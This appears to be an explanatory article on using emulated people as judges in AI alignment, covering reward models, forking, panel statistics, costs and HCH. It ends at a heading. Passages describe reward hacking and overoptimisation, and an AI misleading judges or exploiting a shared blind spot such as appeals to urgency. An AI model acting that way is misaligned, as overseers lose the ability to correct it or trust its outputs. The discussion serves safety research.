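# Alignment methods available to emulated people but not to biological humans

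## Emulated people and the training of designed AI

A whole brain emulation, or emulation, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and choose as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but philosophers and AI researchers discuss the possibility, partly because an operator could copy an emulated person like other software, save them, restart them from the saved point, inspect their workings and change them. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, and much of it relies on humans to judge what an AI has produced. Several proposals would give that job to emulated people, who could do it in ways that biological humans cannot.

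### A person in software

A designed AI is a system that engineers build and train, such as a language model. It may have learned a great deal about people from their writing, but it is not a copy of any of them. An emulation is made by scanning a particular person's brain, and it keeps that person's memories, tastes and moral views.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs because it reproduces the target's internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent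 one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The difference matters for alignment because in the hard cases the overseer (the person, emulated or biological, whose judgements engineers use to train or approve a designed AI) has to judge things that nobody has written about before. A model that has learned only how somebody writes is most likely to go wrong in those cases.

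### Where the idea comes from

Anna Salamon's 2011 abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* begins with an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the general abilities of a human mind) safer. The abstract offers three mechanisms. First, people could use what they already know about human psychology to choose in advance whom to emulate and to design institutions that give emulated people reason to behave well. Second, emulated people could run fast and in many copies, which would let them monitor later, less humanlike systems. Third, fast emulated researchers would get more thinking out of each unit of computing power, which would favour AI built on theory over AI built by brute force.

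Salamon also gave a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. It describes how an emulated person could save a copy of themselves at peak productivity and restart from it later. An institution could also "test and retest" a person from the same saved state, then place them in a narrow role, where their behaviour would be more predictable than any human organisation has managed. Salamon illustrated this with a picture of Foucault's Panopticon, called it dystopic, and allowed that moral objections might rule it out. Salamon also calculated that a project four years ahead of its rivals, with emulated staff running a thousand times faster than people do, would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety.

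Other writers propose using emulations themselves as the safe AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute, summarises Nick Bostrom's reasons: we have experience reasoning about humans, emulations would inherit human values, and the scanning effort would be too large to take anyone by surprise. The review also finds each reason easy to fault. Minds that run much faster than ours may be hard to reason about, human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power, and coarse early models could speed up the development of better ones. A two-day meeting in Oxfordshire, reported in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), revived the proposal, provided that AGI is not too close, effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the acceleration brings no new dangers.

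The requirements for an emulated overseer are lower than that. The person has to judge well, but doesn't have to be made superhuman or put in charge of anything. Neither the abstract nor the talk describes how such judgements would get into an AI, so one has to look at how training works now.

### How human judgement enters training

A chat model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last stage a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such choices and fit a second model to them, the reward model, whose job is to predict how the overseer would score answers that the overseer has never seen. It gives every answer a number r, and the usual assumption ties the numbers to choices like this:

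P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. If A leads by one point, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The AI then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the AI towards answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. The score here is the training signal, a general term for any recorded quantity that training pushes an AI to raise, lower or match. No human looks at most of the answers scored in this stage.

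The arrangement has three weaknesses. The first is that good judgements are scarce. Choosing between two recipes takes a minute, but an expert may need a week to decide whether a long security audit is sound, and will have produced only one comparison by the end of it.

Judges also make mistakes, and an AI can mislead them. They tire, favour the answer they read first, and believe confident prose. Mineault and colleagues, who ask whether humans are a good model for safe AI, note that our heuristics leave us open to manipulation. The fitting procedure cannot separate mistakes from preferences, so the reward model reproduces both.

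Training can also raise a measured score so far that it stops tracking what its makers wanted to measure, which is called overoptimisation. Suppose the judges slightly preferred longer answers, because the longer answers they saw were usually more thorough. The reward model would then score longer answers higher, and training would lead the AI to pad its answers far beyond the point at which any of the judges would have lost patience. Mineault and colleagues use the terms "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law" for the same problem. Collecting more comparisons postpones it, but the AI keeps producing new kinds of answer, and nobody has checked how well the reward model scores those.

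### What an operator could do with an emulated overseer

Copying emulated people addresses the scarcity of careful overseers for training designed AI. One careful overseer can be copied a thousand times, and the copies can take different cases, split one hard question between them, or all judge the same case and vote. Voting corrects fewer errors than it would among a thousand different people, because the copies share one person's mistakes.

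A snapshot is a saved state from which an emulation can start again, and a fork is a copy that starts from a snapshot and then has experiences of its own. If an emulated overseer approves a plan after reading an AI's persuasive case for it, engineers could start a fork from a snapshot taken before the reading and give it the same plan with a plainer argument, or with the arguments in a different order. If the fork reaches a different verdict, the approval depended partly on how the case was presented. A biological overseer can't be tested this way because they remember the first reading. Saving and restoring is therefore mainly a remedy for error and for attempts to mislead, although whoever holds the snapshot could also misuse it by trying different arguments on fresh forks until one succeeds.

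Reading means recording the activity of the overseer's simulated neurons while the overseer judges. A choice between two answers provides a single bit, but the brain state behind it presumably holds more, such as doubt, boredom, or an objection that the person half noticed and did not pursue. Engineers could use some of this information as an additional training signal, or to find out what the overseer was approving of. However, an AI can overoptimise a measured brain state just as it can a button press.

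The boldest operation is to alter the emulation, for instance to make a judge who does not tire or is harder to flatter. This would remove errors at their source, but it risks losing what made the overseer worth having. Salamon warned in the talk that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

Some proposals use the emulated person more as an example for the AI than as a judge. The AI could learn to imitate the person directly, or take as its goal whatever the person would conclude after long reflection. Both methods are meant to avoid overoptimisation by giving the AI a target other than a predicted score, and both need far more of the person's time than rating answers does.

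### The state of brain emulation

To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a working model that fits both. The recordings are the least advanced of the three. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The closest attempts cover roughly 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Complete wiring maps exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest detailed map of human brain wiring covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

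Fly brain research has since moved quickly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the copy cannot form memories because the model has no rules for how its synapses change. In September Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

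That gap is a serious problem for a human overseer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 forum post that relied on an AI's help for many of its rough estimates, suggests that an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The missing rules for how synapses change are hard to get because researchers would have to watch the same synapses over days, and the microscopes that can resolve them in enough detail destroy the tissue. Slightly wrong rules might produce something like a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and character. A frozen emulation restarted for every question could perhaps still choose between two short answers, but it could not study a long case or reflect over months.

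Estimates put the first human emulation decades away, with wide uncertainty. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article to the 2025 report quoted in the forum post, expects it in the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. His estimate also depends on success in emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes as possible within the decade. The experts whose forecasts are collected in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) leave open whether human emulations will ever exist, and expect them in the distant future or after AGI if they do. AGI could shorten the wait, but the forum post still allows a year or more after AGI, because neurons in a dish take months to mature and researchers would have to test the whole procedure on mice first. On these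 estimates, emulated overseers would come too late for the first AGI systems and could help only with their successors.

Some nearer-term projects have similar names. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of data that has yet to be collected. It also reported doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model that learns to predict recorded activity is probably closer to a simulation, in the sense above, than to an emulation of a particular person.

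Mineault and colleagues mention a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience route to AI safety and the least technically feasible. This was probably the workshop described in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. If so, the rating should not carry much weight. Sixteen researchers and specialists met for two hours and sorted their ideas into six families. Small self-selected groups then ranked the families, each on a single criterion. The group ranking impact was told to assume that every approach would succeed and to ignore how long it would take. Its high rating for emulation therefore reflects a few people's view of how valuable finished emulations would be.

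### The standard of comparison

When Salamon wrote, the alternative to an emulated overseer was an unaided human. The alternative now is a biological human assisted by the AI of 2026, which takes away a good part of the emulated overseer's advantage, because an AI judge is software too. Its operators can run a thousand copies, ask it the same question twice from exactly the same state with one word changed, record every internal activation while it answers, and retrain it if they dislike the result. The forum post argues that researchers see more of what happens inside a language model than they would inside an emulated brain, and that they will have spent far more effort testing the model.

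An emulation's distinctive contribution is that it starts as a human being. An AI judge has learned from human writing and choices to predict what people would approve of, so it may carry over the same errors it has to catch. A faithful emulation would make the human judgement itself. The value of this depends on how often the prediction and the judgement differ in cases that matter. The post argues that the benefit is probably small, because language models already contain a rich picture of human values and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains to scan them. It adds that it is not obvious a human being would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. These are fair points against emulating people merely to learn what humans value. They have less force where an overseer must rule on something new, though a living expert with an AI assistant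 can do that too, and much more cheaply.

The post estimates that running one emulated person would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. An hour of that person's work would cost 40 to 200 times what a senior professional charges. If used for nothing else, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would run about 2,000 emulated people.

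Running the model faster does not solve the problem. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the arithmetic for one update takes about 11 microseconds on 20,000 chips. This limits the model to nine times real time, even without counting the time the chips spend exchanging data. With that time included, the post's estimate is about five times real time. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's talk amounts to twenty years of work instead of four thousand.

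These prices are for present hardware, which no one will use to run a human emulation. The cost ratio between emulated and artificial judges is more likely to last, since cheaper chips reduce the cost of both. The 20,000 chips that would run one emulated overseer could today serve between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading language model.

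## Many copies of one person as judges

The simplest way to use an emulated overseer is to have copies of one person do the work of today's hired raters. An operator lets the emulated person rest, explains the task, has them practise on cases with known answers, and saves a snapshot. For each new case, the operator starts a fork from the snapshot, who reads the AI's two answers, looks up whatever needs checking, and gives a verdict after perhaps half an hour. The operator records the verdict and stops the fork, a step that raises its own moral questions. Engineers then fit the reward model to the verdicts as usual. When training leads the AI to write kinds of answers that no fork has seen, the engineers can have more forks judge them and refit the reward model before its scores drift too far from what the judge thinks.

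A biological rater who reads security audits all day gets tired, and may let something pass on Friday that they would have rejected on Monday. The millionth fork is as fresh as the first and applies the same standards, because each fork sees only one case. For the same reason, forks don't improve with experience, so practice before the snapshot has to supply all the skill the task needs. Half an hour of work is also probably too much for an emulation with frozen synapses.

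### Different cases or the same case

An operator with a thousand forks can give each one a different case. The reward model then has more real verdicts to learn from, and more of the AI's new answers resemble something a fork has already judged.

The operator can also give all thousand forks the same case and count the votes. This reduces only random error, which changes from one occasion to the next, such as a misread line or a lapse of attention. The judge's personal bias stays the same each time and affects every vote. Suppose a judge would pick the worse of two answers on 60% of occasions because they like its style. A majority of 101 forks would pick it about 98% of the time. Voting helps as much when the judge leans slightly toward the better answer as it hurts here, so whether it improves the verdicts overall depends on how often the judge leans the right way.

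When training a reward model, it is usually better to have forks judge different cases than the same case repeatedly. Fitting the model already averages out much of the random error, since correct verdicts on similar cases offset a mistaken one. Repetition makes more sense when a single verdict matters a great deal, such as whether to release a new model. It can also measure how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another. Under the formula that relates reward scores to choices, an answer that gets 73% of the votes has a reward score one point higher than the alternative, and a hundred forks would estimate that percentage to within about nine percentage points. A biological judge can't easily provide this estimate because they remember their earlier verdicts.

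Forks started from one snapshot will all think the same thoughts and reach the same verdict if the software is fully deterministic and each fork sees the same words at the same moment. A thousand votes would then carry only as much information as one. The verdicts can vary only if the operator adds random noise to the simulated neurons, as there is in a real brain, or varies the circumstances in which the forks judge.

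### How many people a thousand copies are worth

Suppose a judge has to estimate a number, such as the probability that a plan will cause harm. Part of the error is a bias b that everybody shares. Personal bias comes on top of that and varies from person to person with variance t², and random error varies from occasion to occasion with variance s². If n forks of one randomly chosen person each give an estimate, and the operator takes the average, the expected squared error is

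b² + t² + s²/n

Adding copies shrinks only the last term. If m different people give one estimate each, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + (t² + s²)/m

because their personal biases point in different directions and partly cancel. With an unlimited number of copies, s²/n disappears. The copies then do as well as m different people when t² = (t² + s²)/m, which gives

m = 1 + s²/t²

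If personal bias and random error are equally large, unlimited copies of one person are together as accurate as two different people. They are equivalent to fewer than two people if personal bias is larger.

If t² = 2/3 and s² = 1/3, and we ignore the shared bias, one judge has an expected squared error of 1.00. Ten copies of that judge reduce it to 0.70, and a thousand copies reduce it to 0.67, so the last 990 copies lower the error by only about 0.03. Two different people who each judge the case once reduce it to 0.50.

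Leaving out the shared bias understates every panel's error. With b² = 0.5, the error is 1.17 for the thousand copies and 1.00 for the two people, and no panel, however large, has an error below 0.50. If everyone whom an AI company might scan tends to trust confident prose, scanning more of them will not reduce that bias.

### A million guesses at a casino

The proportions in this example come from *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* by van Dolder and van den Assem (2018). In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a large champagne glass, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest guess. Visitors made about 1.2 million guesses, and around 60,000 people each year guessed more than once, which produced an unusually large set of repeated judgements by the same people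 about the same quantity.

Guessing again did help. In 2013 the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Some of that improvement came from learning, since second guesses were better than first ones even on their own. To remove this effect, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each player's guesses in random order. They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses by one player was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.46 to 1.57 people, which means that the variance of personal bias was about twice that of random error.

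Spacing the guesses out raised the figure. The correlation between two guesses was above 0.8 when players entered them at the same time, and it fell to about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. The part of the correlation that faded with time halved about every eight days. With unlimited time between guesses, the estimate rose to between 1.75 and 1.99 people. However, players chose when to guess again, so those who waited for weeks may have differed from those who did not. Players could also talk to one another in the meantime, so a second guess may have drawn on other people's opinions, which would make repeated guesses by one person look more useful than they are.

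The data also contain a clear case of shared bias. More than 160,000 people took part in 2015, but the typical guess (the geometric mean) was 86% too high and more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

These results apply only partly to emulated judges. A player who guesses twice in a row remembers the first number and may stay close to it, or deliberately spread the guesses to improve the odds. Forks do neither, because no fork knows what the others have answered. But forks from one snapshot share a mood, a train of thought and recent reading, most of which a player who returns after three weeks has lost. The casino data can't separate the effect of remembering a guess from the effect of being in the same state of mind, so they don't show whether forks' guesses would be more or less alike than one player's guesses made minutes apart.

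The usefulness of repeated judgments also depends on the question. Everyone at the casino looked at the same glass, and they differed mainly in eyesight, grasp of the task and skill at geometry. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect personal bias to have more sources in most real decisions, which would make repetition less useful. An overseer judging whether an AI's plan is acceptable is influenced by moral views, professional habits and political expectations, and every fork shares them. The estimate of one and a half people is probably too high for this kind of work.

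### Judges that make the same mistakes

Statisticians have a more general way to put a number on such panels. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of r, the effective number of judges in a panel of n, meaning the number of fully independent judges who would carry as much information, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n independent judges when r = 0 and to one judge when r = 1. Adding judges never raises this equivalent number above 1/r. In the worked example, two copies of the same person correlate at t²/(t² + s²) = 2/3, so ten copies are equivalent to 1.43 independent judges and an unlimited number to 1.5, as before.

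Several groups applied this formula to panels of AI judges in 2026. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two further sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

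In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two AI answers, the task that reward models depend on. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of instruction each, were worth only 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at about 92% each, but their errors overlapped so much that together they were worth only 1.41 independent judges. The study's closest equivalent to a pair of forks was two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge raised the effective number by only 0.11.

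The effective numbers don't give a valid ranking of these panels, and 2.18 is not comparable with the casino's 1.5. The casino figure comes from comparing one person's guesses about a single glass with other people's guesses about it. The correlation in an AI panel is measured across many cases, and it rises when some cases are hard enough to fool every judge. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. When they combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel's effective number rose to 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own.

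A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used 21 AI judges to check whether the text of a product listing supported a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver. By the same formula, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but their majority vote matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single judge did better. The agreement is partly a result of the procedure, because experts reviewed a label only when the panel disagreed with the system that had produced it. In the other 89% of cases, the team accepted the label without review. An expert later rechecked 400 of these accepted labels and overturned only 3%, so the result probably holds for questions this simple.

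The correlations are a bigger problem for claims of certainty. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one AI system's answers are better than another's. One test treats each vote as a separate observation, and the other treats each case as a single observation. On up to 28% of the panels they examined, only the first test found a significant difference. An institution that counted the votes of a thousand forks as a thousand observations would make the same mistake on a much larger scale, because a unanimous vote among forks mainly shows that the person is consistent.

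An AI can also exploit this consistency, because a reward model trained on one person's verdicts reproduces that person's blind spots. If the judge can't resist an appeal to urgency, the reward model will learn to reward such appeals, even with a million verdicts to train on. Checking it against more forks won't expose the error, because they share the weakness. If the judges were drawn from different people, an AI would have to find something that works on most of them.

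### How well experts and models judge safety research

Deciding which AI safety research is worth doing, where nobody can look up the right answer, is closer to the work people would want an emulated expert to do than comparing sentences or laptop stands. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well AI models make such decisions. An AI wrote 135 short research proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

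When the researchers worked alone, they agreed with one another on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident, but just 49% for all judgements. Baig and colleagues then kept only the strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. In a blog post about the study, they add a stricter check, which counts only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. Only 50 of the pairs qualified, and agreement on them was 83%.

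For anyone planning to copy a single expert, the most useful part of the study is why the researchers disagreed. The team recorded the discussions, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6%, the text had confused both of them. These are random errors, and several forks reading the same proposal would probably correct many of them. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 9%, one of them did not know about earlier work. Every copy of a researcher would share that researcher's expectations, priorities and gaps in knowledge, although a better briefing could fill the gaps. These shared causes account for 53% of disagreements and the random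 errors for 23%, a ratio of roughly two to one. The casino's ratio is similar, but a count of disagreements is not a variance, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Discussion seems to have improved agreement, while averaging did not. Agreement was 68% after partners talked. Averaging their scores from before the discussion gave 57%, no better than the 59% for strongly confident researchers working alone. Each figure is based on 44 to 70 pairs, so the difference could be partly luck. Still, the gain plausibly came from people telling each other things they did not know. Forks of one person have less to tell each other. They could point out a misread sentence, but they would rarely mention a paper the others had never heard of.

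Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, picked the experts' choice only 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Some of this poor performance looks fixable. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

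The test favours humans by design, because the right answer is whatever a researcher confidently preferred. It still suggests that on hard questions of this kind a human judge contributes something that current models lack, and that much of this contribution varies from person to person. The researchers also had only about six minutes for each proposal before the discussions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion with so few resources. A fork could have a week for each proposal if someone paid for it.

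### Making the judges less alike

According to the formulas, the most effective remedy is to emulate more people. If ten people supply a hundred forks each, the expected squared error in the worked example falls to 0.07, a tenth of the error with a thousand copies of one person. Nearly all of that improvement comes from having ten people, since even one fork of each would reduce the error to 0.10.

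Each additional person requires another scan, and the ten would have to differ in ways that matter to the task. Ten volunteers from the same laboratory might share most of their professional assumptions. Different origins may not be enough, because AI models from different companies turned out to be much less independent than their origins suggest. In Kohli's data, two models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. This estimate may not hold for ten particular people, because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each case from the pooled human answers, as if the annotators were interchangeable.

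An easier remedy is to brief forks of the same person differently. One fork might read the AI's answer alongside a list of known failures, another might first hear the best objections, and a third might have to argue for the rejected answer before voting. Psychologists have found that people gain more from a second estimate when they have to base it on different assumptions from the first. The results are less encouraging for AI judges, where the briefing is a prompt. Scarinci and colleagues found that three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, against 89.9% for a single model with three prompts. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different styles of prompt shared their errors just as much as judges with the same one. In Kohli's panel, asking models to reason step by step before answering increased the overlap, lowering the effective number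 from 2.18 to 1.94. But these experiments changed wording and format, and a briefing that gives a fork new facts could do more, as the disagreements over unknown earlier work suggest.

Forks could also live through different weeks before they judge. The casino results imply that about a month apart removes most of the resemblance that time can remove. To avoid the expense of giving every fork its own month for half an hour of judging, an operator could run one emulated person for a year and save a snapshot every week. Forks from all 52 snapshots could then judge each case. If the casino's ratio applies, this raises the ceiling from about one and a half people to just under two. Forks that live apart for years might drift further, perhaps far enough to count as different judges, but the casino competitions lasted seven weeks and so provide no evidence about that.

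A panel that mixes humans and AI models may be worth more than any of these refinements. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models and the weak models each shared many errors within their own group, but the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. A human judge probably makes different mistakes from an AI, so one person's vote could add more independent information than another ten models. Nobody has measured this for emulated people, and Kohli lists panels of humans and models as an open question. If a mixed panel works with an emulated person, it would also work with a biological human.

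### The price of a million verdicts

Having copies of one judge repeat the same case soon adds little, so the main reason to copy a judge is to cover more cases. Whether that is practical depends on how much computation it takes. Suppose a reward model needs verdicts on a million cases and each takes half an hour, for a total of 500,000 hours, or 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds, of the emulated person's time. If the emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second of that time, the whole job takes 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

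Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires, so the figure of 10¹⁸ could be far too high or far too low. About 10¹⁵ might be enough if a synapse can be described by little more than a single number, but the software might need 10²² if it has to follow electrical currents along every branch of every neuron. The table shows the cost for all three figures, assuming that an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously and rents for $2 an hour, the rate used in the forum post's estimates for running an emulation.

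| Operations per second of the judge's time | Operations for a million cases | Chips per judge | Total cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 | $1 million | 5 hours |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1,000 | $1 billion | 7 months |
| 10²² | 1.8 × 10³¹ | 10 million | $10 trillion | 5,700 years |

Real software would cost more because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The bill would be $10 to $40 billion at the forum post's hourly price for an emulation running at ordinary speed, or about $4 billion if the post's faster arrangement on 20,000 chips worked.

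The judging could cost more than training the model it was meant to align. OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. If such a run lasted three months, which is a guess, and each GPU cost $2 an hour, it would cost about $430 million. The judging would cost more than twice that on the middle estimate, and roughly ten to a hundred times the cost of training with the forum post's prices.

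Biological experts are much cheaper than that. The forum post's comparison with senior professionals implies that they charge $400 to $500 an hour, so 500,000 hours would cost $200 to $250 million and take 250 people a year. Their personal biases would differ, so most would partly cancel in the reward model. Copies of one person are better only if the task calls for a single standard or if fewer than 250 people can do it well. Some narrow specialities may have only a handful of such people, and copying one of them could then be the only way to get a million verdicts of that quality.

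AI judges cost far less. The software developer Simon Willison gave the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that rate, a judge that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs 35 cents per case, or $350,000 for the million cases. A long case with 100,000 tokens to read and 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs $2. For simple checks, the 21 judges at Amazon gave 267,246 verdicts for $290.50, about a tenth of a cent each.

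The order of these prices depends heavily on the first column of the table. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an emulated expert would cost about a dollar a verdict, which is within the price range of an AI judge and a small fraction of a professional's fee. At about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, emulated judges are no longer cheaper than professionals, even if data delays never slow the chips. That threshold will rise as chips get cheaper, since professional fees are unlikely to fall with them.

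A sensible operator would send only some of the million cases to human judges, whether emulated or biological. Scarinci and colleagues had experts rule only on the 11% of labels that their AI panel disputed, and checked a sample of the rest. If AI judges left only the hardest 10,000 cases to people, judging those would take 5,000 hours. Emulated judges would cost $10 million on the middle estimate, or $100 to $400 million at the forum post's price. Biological experts would cost $2 to $2.5 million, but three of them would need most of a year, while 10,000 forks could finish in half an hour with enough chips.

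## Copies that divide a hard question among themselves

A fork can compare two short reports in half an hour, but can't find out in that time whether a million lines of code contain a hidden back door. Ten thousand forks who each try to review all the code won't do any better. The copies have to divide a task this large among themselves, and somebody has to combine their results.

### Humans Consulting HCH

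Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes the best-known way for copies to divide a hard question among themselves. A person is given a question and can ask sub-questions of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

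In the back-door case, the copy at the top might divide the program into five parts and ask whether an outsider could use each part to gain control. The copy who gets the part that handles logins knows nothing about the other four, and asks five narrower questions about that part. After six rounds of splitting, each copy at the bottom reads 64 lines and reports whether those lines do what they should. The answers then pass back up, with each copy combining five into one, and no copy reads the whole program.

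Taken literally, the definition never ends, because every copy can consult another. A commenter on the post pointed out that many sets of answers might satisfy the definition, some of them strange. For instance, if every copy repeated what the next one said, any answer would be consistent. A real tree avoids this because the copies at the bottom must answer without consulting anyone.

Biological humans can only approximate the scheme. At half an hour per question, one person would need about five years of full-time work to answer every question in the six-level tree, and would remember earlier questions while answering later ones. Experimenters have therefore given the questions to different people. The usual plan for AI training replaces the copies with a model that learns to imitate the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a loop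 in which a human answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to imitate that assisted human, and the human then works with the improved model. The loop reaches HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time. An operator with a snapshot of an emulated person could run the scheme as written by starting a fork for every question.

### A tree of 19,531 copies

If every copy asks five sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the top, the number of copies is

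1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

If each copy works for half an hour, the total is about 9,800 hours. Copies on the same level can work at the same time, so with enough chips the answer takes three and a half hours. One such answer costs about $20 million on the middle estimate of computing costs used above for a million verdicts, and $200 million to $780 million at the forum post's prices. An institution might pay that to decide whether to release a dangerous system, but not to collect training examples for a reward model.

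Errors are a worse problem than cost. Suppose the final answer is right only if all 19,531 copies answer correctly, and each copy independently fails 1% of the time. The tree would contain 195 mistakes on average, and the chance of success would be 0.99 to the power of 19,531, or about 1 in 10⁸⁵. To succeed even half the time, each copy could fail only once in 28,000 questions. EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, an early test of decomposition with a language model, had the same problem on a small scale. Every step had to be right, and mistakes increased as the problems got deeper.

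Repetition can make the tree reliable as long as the errors are random. If three forks answer each question and the majority decides, the tree's chance of success rises to 0.3%. With five forks it is 82%, and with seven it is 99.3%, though seven forks need seven times as much computation as one.

Personal bias invalidates this calculation. If this person would get one sub-question in a thousand wrong every time, the tree contains about twenty such questions, and its chance of success is three in a billion, no matter how many forks vote. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a procedure has to ask different questions to get around such errors.

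So a useful check makes the person approach the question differently. The operator could ask a second fork to write an input that breaks the same 64 lines, and then run it, instead of asking again whether the lines are safe. Another group of forks could divide the program by type of attack instead of by file, and a copy higher up could then examine the places where the two groups disagree. Tests that a computer can run are the most valuable, since they don't depend on anyone's judgement, and another person or an AI model can catch errors that the emulated person would keep repeating. The other remedy is to build arguments that still hold when a few answers are wrong, which the calculation above assumes is impossible.

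### Experiments with people who see only a part

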